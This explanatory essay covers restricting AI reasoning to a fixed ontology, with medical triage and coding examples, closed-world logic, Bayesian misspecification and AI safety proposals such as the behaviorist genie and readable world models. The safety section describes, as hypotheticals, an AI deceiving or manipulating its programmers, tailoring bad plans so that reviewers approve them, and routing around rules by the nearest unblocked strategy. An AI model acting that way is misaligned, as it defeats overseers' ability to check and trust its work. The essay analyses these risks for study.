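# Restricting AI reasoning to a fixed ontology, and what happens when the world exceeds it

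## What a fixed ontology is and how the world can exceed it

In computer science, an ontology is the set of kinds of things, properties and relations that a system can represent. A payroll system's ontology contains employees, salaries and tax codes, but not friendship. An ontology is fixed when designers settle its contents in advance and the system cannot add to them while it runs. The most familiar form is a closed vocabulary, a finished list of concepts from which every description or answer must come, like the options in a drop-down menu.

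Many AI systems work under such a restriction. Expert systems, which apply hand-written rules to a problem, can use only the terms in their rules. Engineers use a formal language with a fixed set of terms to prove mathematically that a system is safe. Language models can write about almost anything, but programmers often make them answer by filling in a form. Some AI safety researchers would deliberately confine powerful systems to known concepts, because a system is easier to check when people know every concept it uses. Ontology mismatch occurs when something that matters has no correct expression in the system's ontology. If an AI cannot represent something people care about, it cannot deliberately protect it. Whether a fixed ontology makes an AI easier or harder to align with what people want depends on whether the benefit of easier checking outweighs the harm from ontology mismatch.

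The word "ontology" comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists, but computer scientists use it for something they build. According to *Ontology* (Gruber, 2009), an ontology supplies the basic terms for modelling a domain (classes such as "patient", attributes such as "age", relationships such as "treats"). It also includes constraints that keep the use of these terms consistent, for example that every patient has exactly one main complaint.

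Any such set of terms leaves something out. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, compare it to "a strong pair of glasses" that sharpens part of the world and blurs the rest. They make an exception for mathematical objects, which a computer can represent exactly. They argue that a system reasoning about anything else will eventually reach a false conclusion if it reasons long enough and broadly enough, even if its logic is sound. Closed systems differ from open ones in that they cannot repair an omission while they run.

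### A patient who fits no category

A hypothetical triage program sorts emergency patients by urgency, using four complaint categories: chest pain, shortness of breath, injury and diabetes. A nurse enters the complaint, and the program assigns a category, displays that category's questions and sets a maximum waiting time. A 78-year-old woman arrives who has felt exhausted for three days and has stopped eating. She has no pain, is breathing normally, has not fallen and is not diabetic.

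Patients like her are common. Arvig, Mogensen and colleagues (2022), in *Chief Complaints, Underlying Diagnoses, and Mortality in Adult, Non-trauma Emergency Department Visits*, studied 223,612 visits in southern Denmark, where nurses picked each patient's complaint from a limited list. The largest group was "non-specific symptoms" at 19.3%, ahead of abdominal pain at 16.3%.

### Fixed concepts and fixed primitives

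With four labels, the program can give only four answers, or 2⁴ = 16 if it could tick any number of them at once, including none. Designers could give it a longer list, or they could give it primitives (concepts the system takes as given) and rules for combining them. Ten body sites, ten kinds of complaint and three durations make 23 primitives, and choosing one from each group yields 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 descriptions. If a rule can apply to its own results, as "caused by" can (pain caused by swelling caused by a fall), the number of definable concepts has no upper limit.

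The World Health Organization (WHO) uses both methods in ICD-11, the current revision of its International Classification of Diseases. Some codes name a whole condition, such as pneumonia due to a particular bacterium. For other conditions, coders combine codes. A urinary tract infection with a drug-resistant strain of *E. coli*, for example, takes one code for the infection and a second for the resistant strain. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* explains that combining codes lets a limited range of categories cover many clinical concepts.

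Combination has its own problems. Cimino, in *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, points out that free combination also generates nonsense, such as a "compound greenstick fracture of the stapes", a tiny bone in the middle ear. Choosing the primitives is hard too. "White" works in "white conjunctiva" but not in "Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome", where it is a surname. The 26 letters of the alphabet could spell every medical concept, but they would make poor primitives because they carry no medical meaning to combine. Cimino's 1998 requirements remain a yardstick. SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies*, teaching material based on a January 2026 guide, explains how a major medical vocabulary meets each one in turn.

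An ontology that can generate infinitely many concepts may still lack the right one. Adding even numbers together produces infinitely many numbers but never an odd one. If the triage program's only kinds of complaint are pain, swelling and bleeding, it can describe pain in ever finer detail but still can't describe exhaustion.

### Where the restriction sits

A restriction can apply to a system's inputs, its reasoning steps, its outputs or actions, or the terms that define its goal. What happens to the exhausted woman depends on which of these is restricted.

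If the intake screen offers only four boxes, the program never receives any record of the patient's exhaustion, and no later reasoning can recover it. If the nurse can type freely but the program's rules mention only the four categories, a doctor may still read the notes on file, but they don't affect the program's conclusion unless they are translated into one of those categories.

Language models are often restricted only in what they output. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), models receive a conversation between a triage nurse and a patient and must reply with an urgency level from 1 to 5. One variant draws five replies and takes the majority, which may make the answer steadier but cannot produce a sixth level. A separate task fixes the format but leaves the vocabulary open, as the same models must state the patient's complaint in one line with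 a set opening, but in their own words. Gruber notes that a program can use an ontology's terms at its interface without storing its knowledge in them, so a closed output reveals little about the concepts behind it.

A restriction is hardest to notice when it is in the goal. Suppose the hospital sets the program to minimise delay for patients with chest pain, shortness of breath, injury or diabetes. Even if the program took in the woman's whole story, correctly inferred that she was gravely ill and could summon a doctor, it would put her last, because its goal does not count her delay.

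### Three kinds of mismatch

In the woman's case, a concept is missing, so no category applies to her. Chest pain is an example of a concept that is too coarse. It correctly covers both a heart attack and a strained muscle, but if the program gives all chest pain the same waiting time, it treats the two as equally urgent. Whether a concept is too coarse depends on its use. Cimino observes that a general practitioner might be reluctant to choose among fine-grained types of diabetes, while a specialist might require them.

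The program's diabetes category has a deeper fault, which is that it covers two different diseases. Diabetes mellitus is a disorder of blood sugar and diabetes insipidus is a disorder of water balance, though they share some symptoms, chiefly thirst and heavy urination. Cimino considers plain "diabetes" too vague to have a useful medical meaning. A program that responds to it by checking blood sugar is applying a rule for diabetes mellitus to patients who may have diabetes insipidus. Splitting a concept can also make old records inaccurate. Doctors once used the diagnosis "non-A-non-B hepatitis", and Cimino warns against renaming that code "hepatitis C" because a patient with the old diagnosis in 1980 did not necessarily have hepatitis C.

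Some concepts have to be replaced rather than divided into finer ones. In an ordinary circuit diagram, a resistor is a single component and signals travel instantly along the connections. Davis and colleagues explain that when an engineer has to account for the finite speed of signals, the resistor may need to be described as an extended medium through which a wave passes. Better measurements of the resistor as a single component would not supply this new description.

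A missing concept is the easiest of these faults to notice, because someone looks for a category and doesn't find one. A coarse or split concept still provides a label that seems to fit.

Mismatch differs from ordinary uncertainty. If a man arrives unconscious, the nurse may not know whether he has an injury or a diabetic emergency, but the right answer can still be on the list, and more information would settle it. More information about the exhausted woman only makes it clearer that her complaint is not on the list. For ICD-11, WHO instructs coders to use "unspecified" when the record lacks the detail needed to choose a category, and "other" when the record is specific but the list has no category for it. Many systems make no such distinction. A program that must divide 100% of its confidence among four categories might assign 25% to each for both the woman and the unconscious man, so its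 output would not distinguish the two situations.

Listed cases can also become more or less common. On an icy day, injuries may double, and the program's expectations will be off, but its list will still cover the patients. Machine-learning terms do not match this distinction exactly. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) uses "label shift" for a change in the distribution of labels, but puts new classes under "feature shift", together with familiar classes that look different, such as dogs shown in drawings instead of photographs. These lecture notes' closest notion to a closed vocabulary is the "closed set assumption", the implicit assumption in a model trained only on cats and dogs that the world contains nothing else.

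### What can happen to an unlisted case

The program may force a fit by assigning the woman to the nearest category, perhaps shortness of breath. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) describes a related practice, in which patients' messages receive one of four labels. Human annotators could flag a message as lacking important clinical details, but they still had to label it. They used the safest reasonable reading and chose the more urgent of two plausible neighbouring labels, which pushes errors towards caution. The flag marks uncertainty more than mismatch, but the result is similar, because anyone who receives only the label cannot tell a clear case from a guess.

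The program may also return nothing. In the Danish data, 12.9% of visits had no recorded complaint. These patients were younger than the others and had fewer other illnesses, yet after adjustment for such factors they had higher odds of dying within seven days than any other complaint group. Arvig and colleagues suggest that complaints may have gone unrecorded because of work pressure or because patients were too unstable to explain themselves. The blanks therefore do not prove that the list had failed, but a hospital would make a serious mistake if it treated a blank as "nothing wrong".

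Some standards forbid whatever their lists leave out. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, lets designers declare a list of codes "required", and a record with an unlisted code is then invalid. In a worked example from HL7, whose patient is a coyote, the list includes "unable to avoid obstacles when running" but not "struck by falling rock or stone", so a record could use the first but not the second. A record with a written description and no code would also be invalid.

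Contradiction arises when a case breaks a constraint in the ontology. If every patient must have exactly one of the four complaints, and the nurse truthfully enters that this patient has none, the two statements cannot both be true. A well-built program reports the inconsistency and stops, but a worse one keeps reasoning from the contradictory statements.

Designers can prepare for this with an escape value, a permitted answer such as "unknown" or "none of these". The Manchester Triage System, widely used in European emergency departments, has 52 flow charts meant to cover every complaint, and one of them, "unwell adult", is for patients with nothing specific to report. *The presentational flow chart "unwell adult" of the Manchester Triage System* (Brutschin, Kogej and colleagues, 2021) examined 14,636 visits to a hospital in Bonn. Nurses used "unwell adult" 1,143 times, making it the third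 most common chart. Among these patients, 3.6% died in hospital, compared with 1.5% of the others. Of those who died, nurses had given one of the two most urgent levels to 34% of the "unwell adult" group and 76% of the rest. The levels were also worse at separating patients who died from those who survived in the "unwell adult" group, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.83 for the other charts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

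Emergency operators in Bergen, Norway, were instead more likely to rate non-specific cases as urgent. They sort calls with an index of 42 chapters, one of which is "Non-specific problem". *Characteristics and mortality of patients categorised with non-specific symptoms* (Smievoll, Folkedal and colleagues, 2025) found that 7.3% of the calls studied fell under that chapter, and that operators rated 52% of these as acute, against 43% of the others. Thirty-day mortality was 6.94%, against 4.81% for the others. In both cities the catch-all patients were older on average, and neither comparison of death rates corrects for age, so the excess deaths can't simply be attributed to the vague label. But the two cases suggest that the usefulness of an escape value depends on the procedure behind it, since "None of these" can lead to a higher or lower priority for the patient.

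Cimino would eliminate catch-all terms because they are defined only by exclusion, so their meaning changes whenever the rest of the list does. If the triage program gained a category for fever, fewer patients would be listed under "other" even though the patients were the same. Arvig and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of "non-specific symptoms". They want it to remain a category of exclusion because a positive definition would require an exhaustive list of subcategories. They disagree partly because Cimino is concerned with records that someone will interpret years later, whereas a triage nurse needs somewhere to put a patient now.

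An escape value also does little when the listed concepts are too coarse. Besides required lists, HL7's *ValueSet binding-strength* (2025) describes "extensible" ones, which allow another code or free text when human review finds that the list does not cover the concept. But HL7's *Guidance for FHIR IG Creation* requires a listed code whenever one can represent the concept "at some granularity". A torn aorta is chest pain at some granularity, so if a list has a code for chest pain but none for a torn aorta, the chest pain code must be used.

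The remaining response is to extend the list. With a closed vocabulary, people have to do this between runs, and a category added next year comes too late to help the exhausted woman. Additions can also make older records harder to find. In Cimino's example, doctors record "pneumonia" with the modifier "left lower lobe", and a later edition adds a single code for the combination. Anyone who searches for the new code alone will miss the older patients. Cimino accepts that such duplication will happen and asks for formal definitions that let software detect that the two descriptions are equivalent.

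### Why designers close the list

Despite these drawbacks, designers have several good reasons to close a vocabulary. One is that it makes a program easier to check. If the triage program's decision depends on four categories and ten yes-or-no questions, a tester can run all 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 possible cases, which would be impossible if the program took any sentence a patient might say. Even where codes combine, as in ICD-11, software can verify that a combination obeys the rules.

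A finished list also makes the program's behaviour easier to predict. Before the first patient arrives, the hospital knows every category the program can assign and can attach a procedure to each. Similarly, the Danish departments limited the choice of complaints so that different nurses would record them consistently.

The purpose Gruber stresses most is interoperability, the ability of separate systems to exchange information. Cimino describes an attempt to pass patient data automatically from a hospital's records to a diagnostic expert system. The main obstacle was that the two used different vocabularies, even though the same developers had built both.

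Finally, a closed list of outputs limits what a system can do. A triage program that can return only a category and a waiting time cannot prescribe a drug or send a message, whatever goes on inside it. But the list limits only the kinds of action available, not how much harm each can cause, since a patient given too long a waiting time can die.

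## Proposals to confine an AI to known concepts for safety

Some AI safety researchers propose restricting systems far more capable than a triage program, either to stop them from thinking about dangerous subjects or to keep their thinking in terms that people can read. The proposals limit the subjects an AI may model, the physical laws in its world model (the description of the environment it uses to predict the effects of actions), the language it writes that model in, or the reasoning steps it may take.

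These proposals are theoretical, and nobody has built a powerful AI based on any of them and measured whether it is safer. A common objection is that a system searching hard for good predictions may rebuild forbidden or unreadable concepts from the permitted ones.

### Keeping an AI ignorant of people

The "behaviorist genie" is a hypothetical AI that understands physical objects and technology very well but does not model minds in detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, described it on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of the subject. A "genie" is an AI that carries out assigned tasks, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about people's inner lives. The AI could use only a short list of approved, simple models of people. This would make it hard for the AI to deceive its programmers, because deception requires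 predicting what they will believe. The AI would also be less likely to simulate a person in enough detail for the simulation to suffer, or to reason about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. Yudkowsky hoped it could still do engineering important enough to be worth the trouble.

Arbital describes two ways to build an AI that models minds only in approved ways. The AI could detect when a problem is becoming one about minds and switch to an approved model. Alternatively, people could review each new subject before the AI may model it, and never approve psychology. The second method needs constant attention from reviewers, who would get 86,400 requests a day if the AI tried to open a new subject every second.

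Kumar and Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that an AI without models of people would be easier to check. For example, if an AI that knows nothing about its expert reviewers designs a transit system for a new city, a plan that looks good to them probably is good, but an AI that has learned what they approve of may have found a plan that only looks good.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the AI's plans are sound, and that reviewers pass every sound plan and one in ten of the bad ones. Out of 100 plans, 50 sound ones and 5 bad ones get through, so an approved plan is sound 91% of the time. If the AI tailors its bad plans to the reviewers and they all pass, the figure falls to 50%, the same as without review. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that the AI's ignorance does not remove the problem altogether. When reviewers reject a plan and engineers adjust the AI until its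 plans pass, the adjustments also favour plans that fool reviewers, though more weakly.

They also expect programming errors to do less harm in an AI that knows little about people. If someone accidentally reverses the sign of an AI's goal, one built to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, while one built around human preferences will work against those preferences.

The same ignorance makes an AI harder to direct. If it is designing a transit system, someone has to turn what passengers need into a specification that an AI with no concept of a passenger can use. Kumar and Garrabrant note that explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about, and this AI could not notice the omission. Its ignorance would also be incomplete, because even a set of abstract puzzles contains a little information about whoever composed it.

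A stricter version would allow only the concepts of fundamental physics. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's existential-risk site, suggests that such an AI would find it harder to model human psychology and therefore to manipulate people. It also raises the question of whether designers could "lock" an AI's ontology without damaging its ability to learn, since a general learner may need new concepts to revise its beliefs. Even if they could, manipulation would take more computation but would still be possible. People are physical objects, so an AI with enough computing power could predict what someone will do from the motion of their atoms without having any concept of a person.

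In a related proposal, STEM AI, developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, while inspecting its internals to check that it reasons about nothing else. Such a system might help to cure diseases, but it could not help align other AIs with human wishes, because that work involves reasoning about humans. Despite the restriction, it might also design another system that reasons about people.

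Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, raised the main objection to his own idea. Facts are connected, so an AI that must predict everything except the contents of your basement will probably build something that does the job of a basement model without technically being one. For example, it needs a stand-in for the furnace to predict your gas bill. A mathematician who must not know whether 333 is prime would have to avoid adding up its digits (they sum to 9, so 333 is divisible by 9) and avoid multiplying 3 by 111. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern, in which a rule blocks the option an AI rates highest and the AI's next choice may be the most similar option that the rule fails to cover.

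Yudkowsky answers that an exclusion made for safety may not have to be perfect. The basement problem is worst for an AI that must predict everything else as accurately as possible. An AI that designs machines could give up some accuracy, and even an incomplete exclusion of psychology might be enough to prevent it from manipulating people. This is plausible for a moderately capable system, but less reassuring as the system gets better at filling gaps in its knowledge.

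In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to make an AI keep such an exclusion while modifying itself. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented on Arbital that the idea was not worth much thought yet. He doubted that people would accept such a large loss of usefulness, and he thought an AI that becomes dangerous when it thinks about people has a deeper fault that would cause trouble anyway. The behaviorist genie is still a sketch, and AI development has since gone in the opposite direction. Kumar and Garrabrant had warned that training on human text and video was much more likely to produce models of people than training in a computer-generated world. As of 2026, the leading general-purpose systems are language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing.

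### Fixing the laws of physics by hand

Designers could try to make the AI's whole world model readable instead of banning subjects. If programmers could find the part that represents diamonds, they could check what the AI believes about diamonds, or define the goal "make diamonds" directly in terms of that part. Guaranteed safe AI, an approach that aims to prove systems safe, also needs a world model that people can check.

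*The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines one way to get such a model. An "optimizer" is any procedure that searches many candidates for the best-scoring one, and "semantics" means what the parts of a model stand for. The post starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every possible computer program and keeps those that have predicted the observations correctly so far. These programs predict well, but nobody can tell which part of one represents a diamond.

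So the designers write part of the program themselves. They use software that simulates quantum chemistry (the behaviour of atoms and molecules) as the model's fixed laws of motion. The machine searches only for an initial state of the simulated world and a "bridging law", a rule that translates the simulated state into what the AI's camera should show. If *s* is the initial state, *f* is one step of the hand-written physics and *g* is the bridging law, the model's prediction after *t* steps is *g*(*f*ᵗ(*s*)), where *f*ᵗ means *f* applied *t* times.

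They intend *s* to describe where the real atoms are. Since they know how their software stores a carbon atom, they should be able to search the state at any moment and find the diamonds, which consist of carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The post argues that this will fail.

1. Real computers consist of atoms, so a good enough simulation of atoms can contain a computer. The technical term is "Turing-complete", meaning that with enough space the simulation can carry out any computation.
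2. Some of the possible initial states therefore describe a computer running a program, and not the world in front of the camera.
3. That program can predict the camera's images by any method at all. It can use better physics than the designers wrote, and it can model distant objects roughly and nearby ones finely. The chemistry software has to treat every atom in the same detail.
4. The bridging law can read these predictions straight from the simulated computer's memory.
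5. The search scores candidates by their predictions, and a good score does not require *s* to mean what the designers intended. If the simulated computer predicts better or more cheaply, the search will select it.

Simulating a computer atom by atom saves effort because the alternative is to simulate the whole planet this way, and the Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms.

The designers would then inspect the winning state and find correctly labelled carbon atoms that are parts of a simulated computer. Any information the model had about real diamonds would be in that computer's memory, in a code nobody chose. The chemistry software would still be working as written. A ban on simulated computers might stop this failure, but the post's author expects only a small fraction of the combinations of initial state and bridging law to use the chemistry as intended, so the search would probably find another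 unintended use.

The triage program's primitives were too limited to describe exhaustion. The chemistry simulation, by contrast, can describe anything a computer can compute, so the meanings its designers gave its primitives place little limit on what it ends up representing.

An ontology that is wrong about the world can lead to the same result for a different reason. *Ontology identification*, an encyclopedia article on the problem of finding things like diamonds inside an AI's world model, describes a hypothetical agent called AIXI-atomic, which has unlimited computing power but can consider only universes made of classical atoms, roughly as physicists understood them in 1900. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, none of its available hypotheses describes the real universe directly. The simplest one that fits is that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, simulates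 quantum physics and controls the agent's camera. AIXI-atomic has to adopt this hypothesis because its ontology allows no simpler explanation, whereas the simulated computer in the chemistry example is attractive because it is efficient.

Nobody has run either search, and the post acknowledges that a naive version of its own search would be uncomputable, meaning no program could finish it. The argument shows that unintended models are available and gives reasons to expect them to score well, but it does not establish how often a practical search would find one. Ordinary neural networks offer some evidence that training uses labelled parts for purposes other than their labelled ones. According to the post, the inventors of the LSTM, a network with special memory cells, warned in 1997 that early in training it tends to use those cells as constant offsets instead of as memory. More recently,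 researchers at the AI company Anthropic redesigned a network to encourage each neuron to represent a single concept. The post says this did not work, and that they turned to training a second network to pick out the concepts. Researchers have also measured a related effect, concept leakage, in networks that must make predictions through human-named concepts. All these networks are far weaker than the imagined optimiser, and none was trained to model the entire world.

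### Ways to keep the intended meaning

The post leaves open the possibility of readable world models. One option is to restrict the search so tightly that it cannot express an unintended solution. For example, convolutional neural networks, common in image recognition, apply the same pattern detectors at every position in an image. Their design guarantees this property, because training cannot give them different detectors for the left and right sides. But that is one simple property, and a world model under equally tight restrictions might be unable to describe much of the world.

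Designers could also look for a language in which the intended model is the simplest one. *Ontology identification* considers languages built from objects, causes and categories. In a causal model, a programmer can ask what causes the camera's pictures of diamonds, a question that makes no sense for an arbitrary program. The hope is that the best model in such a language would contain a category for diamonds, in a place where programmers know to look. But the article notes that a causal model could instead work by simulating some other program, and then programmers would again not know where to find the diamonds.

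A reader of *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* suggested leaving the language unrestricted and looking for what many successful models have in common. The reader argued that people still recognised strawberries after physicists adopted quantum theory, so the concept should survive in some form across many different models of matter. The reader offered this as a way to narrow the search for human concepts and acknowledged that it does not solve the whole problem.

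### A readable world model with no agent inside

Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, has built a research programme on a similar idea. In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis (2025) proposes building a standalone world model containing no agent that pursues goals. People would read the model as they might a very large and unfamiliar computer program, and use what they learned to, for example, enhance human intelligence or solve alignment.

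The proposal relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that useful concepts reflect real structure in the world, so different minds tend to arrive at the same ones. Ruthenis points out that people can understand very complicated systems even though they can hold only a few things in mind at once. They do this in layers, explaining a body through its organs, organs through tissues and tissues through cells, and each step is simple once the earlier ones are clear. A program that compressed a huge, varied dataset into the shortest possible description should find the same layers, because a short description states each shared pattern only once.

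Ruthenis accepts that the compressor may invent an alien language and write the model in it. As a safeguard, Ruthenis proposes measuring the description's length in a language people already know, such as Python. The compressor then has to define its new language in Python, and every definition adds to that length. Ruthenis expects the shortest description to be a chain of definitions, each simple given the ones before. A neural network would be a poor choice because the description would have to list every parameter. A reader who met an unknown term could trace its definition back to ordinary Python and then work forward.

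This answers the objection more directly than a ban on particular concepts does, since it allows new concepts and tries to make them understandable. Its weakness is the assumption that the shortest description will also be readable. Ruthenis expects some "code golf", the programmers' sport of writing programs in as few characters as possible, which tends to make them cryptic. A more serious difficulty is that a short program can generate a very long list of numbers, as the code that trains a neural network does. If the description already includes the data needed for training, the compressor could include the training code and leave out the parameters, so an unreadable network might add little to the description's length.

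It may also be hard to build such a model without including an agent. Ruthenis warns that the process that creates such a powerful model could itself become dangerous. *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* discusses a related design called Scientist AI, and a commenter on it observed that a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player if someone relabels its outputs as moves.

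An earlier essay behind the programme, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, cites evidence from existing language models that is inconvenient for its argument. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model gave this location when asked about the tower, but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. A model that stored all its information about Rome in one place should have mentioned it. The essay suggests that better-organised world models may appear only in more capable systems. That is possible, but the experiment does not support it.

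In 2025 Ruthenis described one part of the project, the theory of how to learn abstractions, as well developed. A second part, recognising familiar things in unfamiliar forms, had no mathematical formulation yet. Work had barely begun on a third, sorting raw data into sets from which a machine could learn abstractions. Ruthenis said that $40,000 would cover a year's work, and offered critics up to $100 for finding a flaw that would change the plan. The optimistic estimate for the whole project was three to five years.

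### Limiting an AI to steps people can follow

The AI safety company Conjecture proposed restricting how an AI reasons, more than what it reasons about. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) calls for systems whose abilities rest on the same reasoning as people's. A system that played chess well, for example, would play the way a strong human player does. These systems would reproduce the logic of human thought without simulating the brain. Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for any computation that works although nobody understands why, which includes most of modern machine learning. Designers would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it remains. This approach follows the programming language Rust, in which programmers must mark code "unsafe" if the usual guarantees do not apply.

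The main benefit would be a predictable limit on what the system can do. Conjecture argued that laws and institutions assume people of roughly human ability, and that a system within the same range would fail in familiar ways. As a test, an organisation should be able to replace a person with such a system without drastically changing its own behaviour. Conjecture did not claim that the system would share human values or that anyone could safely leave it unsupervised. It hoped people would use these limited systems to work on alignment for more powerful ones.

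The re-encoding objection applies here in a different form. A person can follow each step a computer takes, yet billions of such steps can add up to something nobody understands. Any remaining "Magic" adds to the problem, because a neural network that communicates in plain words may not use them in their ordinary sense. Conjecture answers that the designers would understand the whole system well enough to set limits on it. It is hard to assess how they would achieve this, because the company withheld most technical details to avoid helping competitors that were racing to build more powerful AI.

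Readers of the proposal asked for a concrete research plan and questioned whether anyone would adopt the method. One thought the project would have needed to start seven years earlier to have a chance of keeping up. Conjecture accepted that its path was slower and compared it with the history of computer chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, required a lot of specialised human work, while AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was simpler in some ways and far stronger.

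According to Wikipedia, Conjecture's founder, Connor Leahy, led the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* presents cognitive emulation to customers as AI workflows whose steps users can read, edit and correct. That could help users catch mistakes, but it is a more modest aim than the original one of keeping an AI's abilities within human limits.

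## Logic and probability when a possibility is missing from the list

The imaginary agent AIXI-atomic could cope with quantum experiments because it had enough computing power to model quantum physics using classical atoms. A reasoner with a more limited vocabulary cannot do this. According to formal theories of logic, probability and decision, it usually keeps reasoning without the missing possibility, either treating it as false or dividing its confidence among the wrong alternatives. Its own calculations may never reveal the mistake.

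### Treating what is absent as false

Under the closed-world assumption, a system takes any statement it cannot derive from its stored facts to be false. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) illustrates this with an airline's computer. If a customer asks whether Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse and the database has no such entry, the computer answers no. Under the open-world assumption it would have to answer "unknown", because a missing entry doesn't show that the connection doesn't exist.

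The closed-world rule saves storage. Without it, an airline serving 200 cities would have to record, for each flight, the 39,799 ordered pairs of cities that the flight does not connect. With 1,000 flights, that is nearly 40 million negative facts. The rule also gives more natural answers. In another of Reiter's examples, a database lists which of four teachers teach which of three students. When asked who does not teach student B, a closed-world system returns the two teachers with no entry for B, while an open-world system cannot return anyone.

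Reiter warned that the rule assumes complete knowledge of the domain, though he thought most applications met this condition. An airline has complete knowledge of its own timetable because it decides which flights exist. But a blank in a hospital patient's allergy record may only mean that nobody asked, and a closed-world system would conclude from it that the patient can safely take penicillin.

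The rule can also produce contradictions. Suppose the database records that a flight leaves from gate 4 or gate 5. The system cannot derive that the flight leaves from gate 4, so it treats that as false, and it does the same for gate 5. Together these two conclusions contradict the record. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, a restricted form of statement that cannot express a choice between two positive facts.

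Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, separated the closed-world assumption from "domain closure", the assumption that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. A system can drop both assumptions, but it still allows only for unknown facts that its existing concepts can express. It could leave open whether flight 103 goes to Toulouse, and whether the airline has flights that nobody has entered. But if "connects" is its only relation, it cannot represent a flight that turned back halfway.

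### The qualification problem

Rules about actions have a similar weakness. A rowboat can carry people across a river if it has oars and rowlocks, if none of them is broken, and if they fit each other. In *Circumscription* (1980), John McCarthy observed that however many conditions a programmer adds, someone can always think of another, which is known as the qualification problem. A complete rule would be too long to write or use, so any rule short enough to use will sometimes be wrong.

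McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, illustrated the problem with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two. A difficult listener suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. The puzzle mentions no bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If the puzzler forbids bridges, the listener proposes a helicopter, and later objects to the standard solution because a sea monster might swallow the boat.

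People handle this by assuming that nothing unusual is going on until they learn otherwise. Ordinary mathematical logic cannot reproduce this because it is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more are added. McCarthy's method, circumscription, is non-monotonic. It lets a system assume that the only obstacles to using the boat are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If the facts imply none, the system concludes that the boat is usable. If someone then adds that the boat leaks, that conclusion no longer follows. The closed-world assumption is also non-monotonic, since a new timetable entry can turn a "no" into a "yes".

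However, the system can withdraw the conclusion only if it can represent the new fact. If its vocabulary covers oars and rowlocks but not leaks, nobody can tell it about the leak, and it will keep concluding that the boat is usable. McCarthy accepted that designers would have to put a general category, such as "something wrong with the boat", into the ontology beforehand. This category, a kind of escape value, could stop the system from setting out in a leaking boat, but would not let it determine whether to plug a hole or look for an oar. The designers must also have foreseen that something could go wrong with boats. McCarthy later criticised the medical expert system MYCIN for gaps in its concepts.

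Some researchers suggested using probabilities instead, so that a bridge or a sea monster would be treated as unlikely. McCarthy replied that people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of such possibilities, and they cannot assign a probability to something they have not thought of.

### A coin whose true rate is not on the list

Bayesian reasoners hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*,

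P(*H* given *E*) = P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) ÷ P(*E*).

P(*H*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives. If the prior is zero, the probability stays zero whatever the evidence, even if the hypothesis is true and predicted every observation perfectly. A hypothesis missing from the list can't gain probability either, because it has no prior to multiply.

Statisticians call a model misspecified when the truth is not among the possibilities it includes. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 50% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. The true rate is 40%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 50% hypothesis by 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. After 100 tosses with 40 heads, the odds are 2.5⁴⁰ × 0.625⁶⁰, or about 4,700 to 1 in favour of 50%.

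The agent is now 99.98% sure of something false. It would pay almost 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the next toss is heads, and at that price it would lose about 10p per ticket on average. More tosses make it more certain, and if 1,000 tosses give 400 heads, its odds become a number with 37 digits.

The statistician Robert Berk proved a general version of this result in 1966. Under certain technical conditions, a Bayesian whose list omits the truth ends up with almost all its confidence on the listed hypothesis nearest the truth. The measure of nearness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average advantage per observation that the truth has over a hypothesis in predicting the data. For a coin with true rate *p* and hypothesised rate *q*, it is

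*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

With *p* = 0.4, this comes to 0.020 for the 50% hypothesis and 0.105 for the 20% hypothesis. The difference is about 0.0845 per toss, which over 100 tosses gives odds of *e*^8.45, the same 4,700 to 1. The nearest hypothesis in this sense may not be the numerically closest one. If the true rate were 34.5%, the agent would still settle on 50%, although 20% is closer.

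If two listed hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent may never settle on one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider an agent that allows only heads rates of 20% and 80%, which are equally wrong because the coin is fair. If 100 tosses give 55 heads, an unremarkable result for a fair coin, the agent will favour 80% by 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. A later run of tails could make it favour 20% just as strongly.

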